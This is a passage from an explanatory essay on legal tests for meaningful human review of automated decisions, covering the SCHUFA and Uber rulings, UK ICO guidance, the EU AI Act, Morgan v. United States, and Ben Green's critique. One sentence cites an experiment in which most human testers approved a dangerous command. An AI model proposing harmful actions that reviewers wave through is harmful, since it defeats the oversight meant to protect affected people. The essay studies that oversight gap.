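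The EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan application in almost all cases. The judges held that when a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is already a decision under Article 22. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. They left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

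Their main reason was practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, while SCHUFA had much of the real authority.

The judgment doesn't depend on whether the scores were accurate. A loan officer might sensibly follow a low score because it is accurate, but Article 22 would still apply, since it also protects the applicant's ability to find out what happened and dispute it. The German court's finding concerns only low scores, and bank staff may have used a good deal of judgment about applicants with high ones.

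The ruling's reach is less clear. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The CJEU didn't say how often a client must follow a score before the client "draws strongly" on it, so a lender that weighs the score against several other factors might get a different result.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The court had to examine what a particular reviewer did, which was not necessary in the SCHUFA case eight months later.

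Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The company replied that humans had made these decisions. Its software flagged suspicious behaviour, a specialist team in Kraków investigated, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The lower court had accepted this, but the appeal judges found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner assisted the drivers' side.

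Two facts counted against Uber. It had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the Kraków employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* also includes the second fact in its summary of the case. This fact seems especially important, because a driver may have an innocent explanation for a strange route or a cancelled trip, but a reviewer who sees only the software's fraud signals cannot learn it. Adding a second such reviewer helps little, because both lack the same information.

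This arrangement formally resembles the first stage of the Utah acne pilot, where two physicians must approve each prescription. Uber lost because it could not show that the reviewers had used their right to refuse with any understanding of the case. The judges did not object to the number of reviewers or to the right itself. Their finding was about Uber's evidence, so some of the employees may have been careful.

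One of the Ola drivers' complaints was about penalties deducted from their pay, and the judges treated those as automated decisions too. They also held that companies can't cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithm's decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling in the case of two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union, ADCU.

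### The UK test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The main provisions of this change took effect on 5 February 2026.

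Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful in the UK, though restrictions remain, mainly for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person about it, let them respond, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result. If a human was meaningfully involved, these particular duties don't apply.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official who approves everything without reading it has had that opportunity, so the decisions would not count as entirely automated, although an unused opportunity is not enough for other organisations.

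The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains what it expects in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
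- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

This applies to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. A review after the decision takes effect comes too late. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the human was involved.

If the Utah pilot took place in the UK, these rules would treat its stages differently. The physicians' first-stage reviews could count as meaningful involvement. The later reviews come only after the system has issued a prescription, so if a prescription is a significant decision, both later stages would be solely automated. Because the system uses health data, the company would then need a specific legal ground, such as the patient's explicit consent. The pilot might well be lawful, but the company couldn't describe it as decision-making by physicians.

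In the ICO's view, designing the system doesn't count as deciding either, because designers work long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. But if a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a machine applies that simple rule, the ICO treats the decision as the shop's. The line between a simple rule and a designed system is probably hard to draw in practice. A manager who tells a computer to reject every applicant without a driving licence has set a simple rule, while one who chooses the weights in a "suitability score" has helped to design a system that evaluates people.

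*Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's March 2026 findings on recruitment, examines how employers use automated hiring tools. Most employers thought the tools only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence suggested that many decisions were solely automated. In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but he studied the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time.

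So a manager using a single tool can make both real and nominal decisions in the same afternoon, and an overall approval rate would not distinguish them. The candidates who most need a second look are the least likely to get one, because the tool's output suggests they aren't worth the manager's time.

The ICO's criteria are not final. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator also set a deadline of 20 November for evidence on AI agents, which it sought partly to inform a statutory code, as Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases do or don't count as meaningful human involvement, so they could make the test stricter or looser.

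### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 22 and the UK test apply to decisions about people after an organisation has started using a system. Article 14 of the AI Act begins earlier, with the companies that build high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or border control. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

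- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

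Most of Article 14 is about what overseers *can* do, so a company could comply with those parts by building an excellent interface, even if a tired employee ignores it. The provision on automation bias comes closest to addressing this, but trained people can still have the bias, as the physicians in Qazi's trial did. The separate confirmations for remote identification, however, require people to act in every case.

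Companies also have more time to comply, because amendments in 2026 delayed the duties for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

### "The one who decides must hear"

American courts faced a similar problem long before computers made decisions. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture issued an order capping the fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents said he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence or their arguments, and had relied on what his staff told him.

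In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that, if this was true, the agents had not had the hearing the law required. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Staff could take, sift and analyse the evidence without the Secretary sitting through every session, but the person who made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified it.

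At the trial that followed, the Secretary testified that he had read the agents' written arguments and discussed the case with his staff, but had only dipped into the record, whose transcript ran to more than 10,000 pages. When the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, the judges declined to consider whether that was enough, because it was not a court's function to "probe the mental processes" of the Secretary. They struck down the order instead because the agents had never had a fair chance to learn the government's claims and answer them. In 1941, in a further round of the dispute, the Court said the Secretary should never have been questioned about how he reached his decision.

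Courts normally presume that officials did their job properly. But in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed officials to be questioned about their reasoning if there was a strong showing of bad faith, or if they had left no formal findings and there was no other way to review the decision.

The duty is therefore demanding, but outsiders can rarely enforce it. Limiting enforcement makes sense because if every losing party could cross-examine the official, few decisions would be final, and officials might stop writing candid notes. But the presumption suits a busy Secretary with trusted staff better than it suits someone approving hundreds of AI recommendations a day. Uber had to produce evidence that its reviewers understood what they were doing, while an American official who signs a reasoned order usually doesn't have to show this.

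Software makes some of this easier to check without asking anyone what they were thinking, because it can log whether the reviewer opened the file, how long they spent on it, and how often they departed from the system's advice. Such a log can be used to prove that a reviewer didn't read the file, but not that they understood it.

### Five conditions and the conception test

These rules come from different places and are worded differently, but they set much the same conditions. A reviewer can meet those conditions without having conceived anything in the patent sense.

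| Condition | Where it appears | Could someone meet it without conceiving anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | The ICO's criteria, Article 14 | Yes, if changing it means refusing or reversing it |
| Competence | The Uber ruling, Article 26, the ICO's criteria | Yes |
| Information about the case | *Morgan*, the Uber ruling, the ICO's criteria | Yes |
| Time to consider it | Mostly implied | Yes |
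| Evidence that review alters results | SCHUFA, partly | Yes |

Time gets the least explicit attention. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, says that review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent", but "timely" mainly means "not late". Reviewers also need enough time for each case. A manager who spends three minutes on each of 1,000 job applications needs 50 hours. If the employer allows only five hours, each application gets an average of 18 seconds, which is too short for a real review however much training or authority the manager has.

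The last condition is still only partly law. In the SCHUFA case, the score was found to be the decision partly because low scores nearly always led to refusal. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes a similar suggestion from the ICO that decisions may be solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers also need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. None of these rules sets a minimum rate of disagreement, which is sensible because a minimum would push reviewers to refuse good proposals to meet a quota. A better test is to plant errors in the proposals and see whether reviewers catch them.

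This condition matters because a reviewer can meet the other four and still fail. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command, even though they could have refused it, knew how to code, had the command in front of them and could have taken longer to read it.

The first condition is the only one that overlaps much with conception. Ruth and Morgan, the engineers in the patent office's example, became inventors when they changed the AI's transaxle. A reviewer who rewrites a treatment plan also supplies some of its content. But a reviewer who changes a job applicant's rejection to an acceptance doesn't need a new idea, because there were only two possible answers.

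These rules are easier to satisfy for the decisions they were written for. A loan, a job application or a driver's account usually has two or three possible outcomes, so someone who can reverse the system's choice can obtain any of them. A building design or a piece of software has a vast number of possible versions, and a reviewer could meet all five conditions without ever seeing the one they would have liked best. The law on automated decisions barely addresses this problem, because people disputing a loan aren't worried about options the computer failed to generate.

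Conversely, the patent test counts some work that the ICO's test excludes. Under the patent office's 2024 guidance, Marisa could earn credit for a compound partly because she had built the AI model that generated it. The ICO would not count building the model as evidence that a human took the decision. Each rule suits its purpose, because an inventor's contribution can come years before anyone tests the result, whereas a job applicant needs somebody to consider her own application.

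### The case against human-oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that most rely on oversight that people can't do well. He argues that the policies also reassure the public, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems. And they shift responsibility from the vendors, and from the senior officials who chose the system, to the front-line worker who approved its output.

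The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named the second problem the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human in an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

The UK test also gives employers an incentive to claim meaningful human involvement falsely. The ICO says that employers may either involve a human meaningfully or offer rejected applicants the safeguards for automated decisions. An employer that falsely claims human involvement avoids the expense of both. The rejected applicants then lose the careful review and the right to contest the result, and most will never find out.

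Defenders of the rules can reply that courts have used them to expose sham review. In Amsterdam, the judges blamed Uber rather than the employees in Kraków, and the drivers gained a right to an explanation because the review was a formality. Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires companies to manage risks, use suitable data and make high-risk systems accurate and robust, and it puts duties on both the companies that build the systems and those that use them. Removing the human wouldn't fix a faulty system, and it would remove someone who might catch the occasional obvious mistake.

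This is a good reply when somebody investigates. The Uber drivers had a union, lawyers and two years of litigation behind them. Most people who receive an automated refusal have none of these. Green's criticism is closer to the truth for them, because a company's statement that "a human reviewed your case" will usually go unchallenged.

Green would still allow human review, but before a system goes into use, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public and its representatives could then examine that case. The organisation would have to demonstrate the last of the five conditions beforehand, instead of a claimant having to uncover it afterwards. This would cost more, and experiments can't reproduce every pressure of the real job. But it would put the burden on the people who can change the system, the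 workload and the fallback, none of which the reviewer usually controls.
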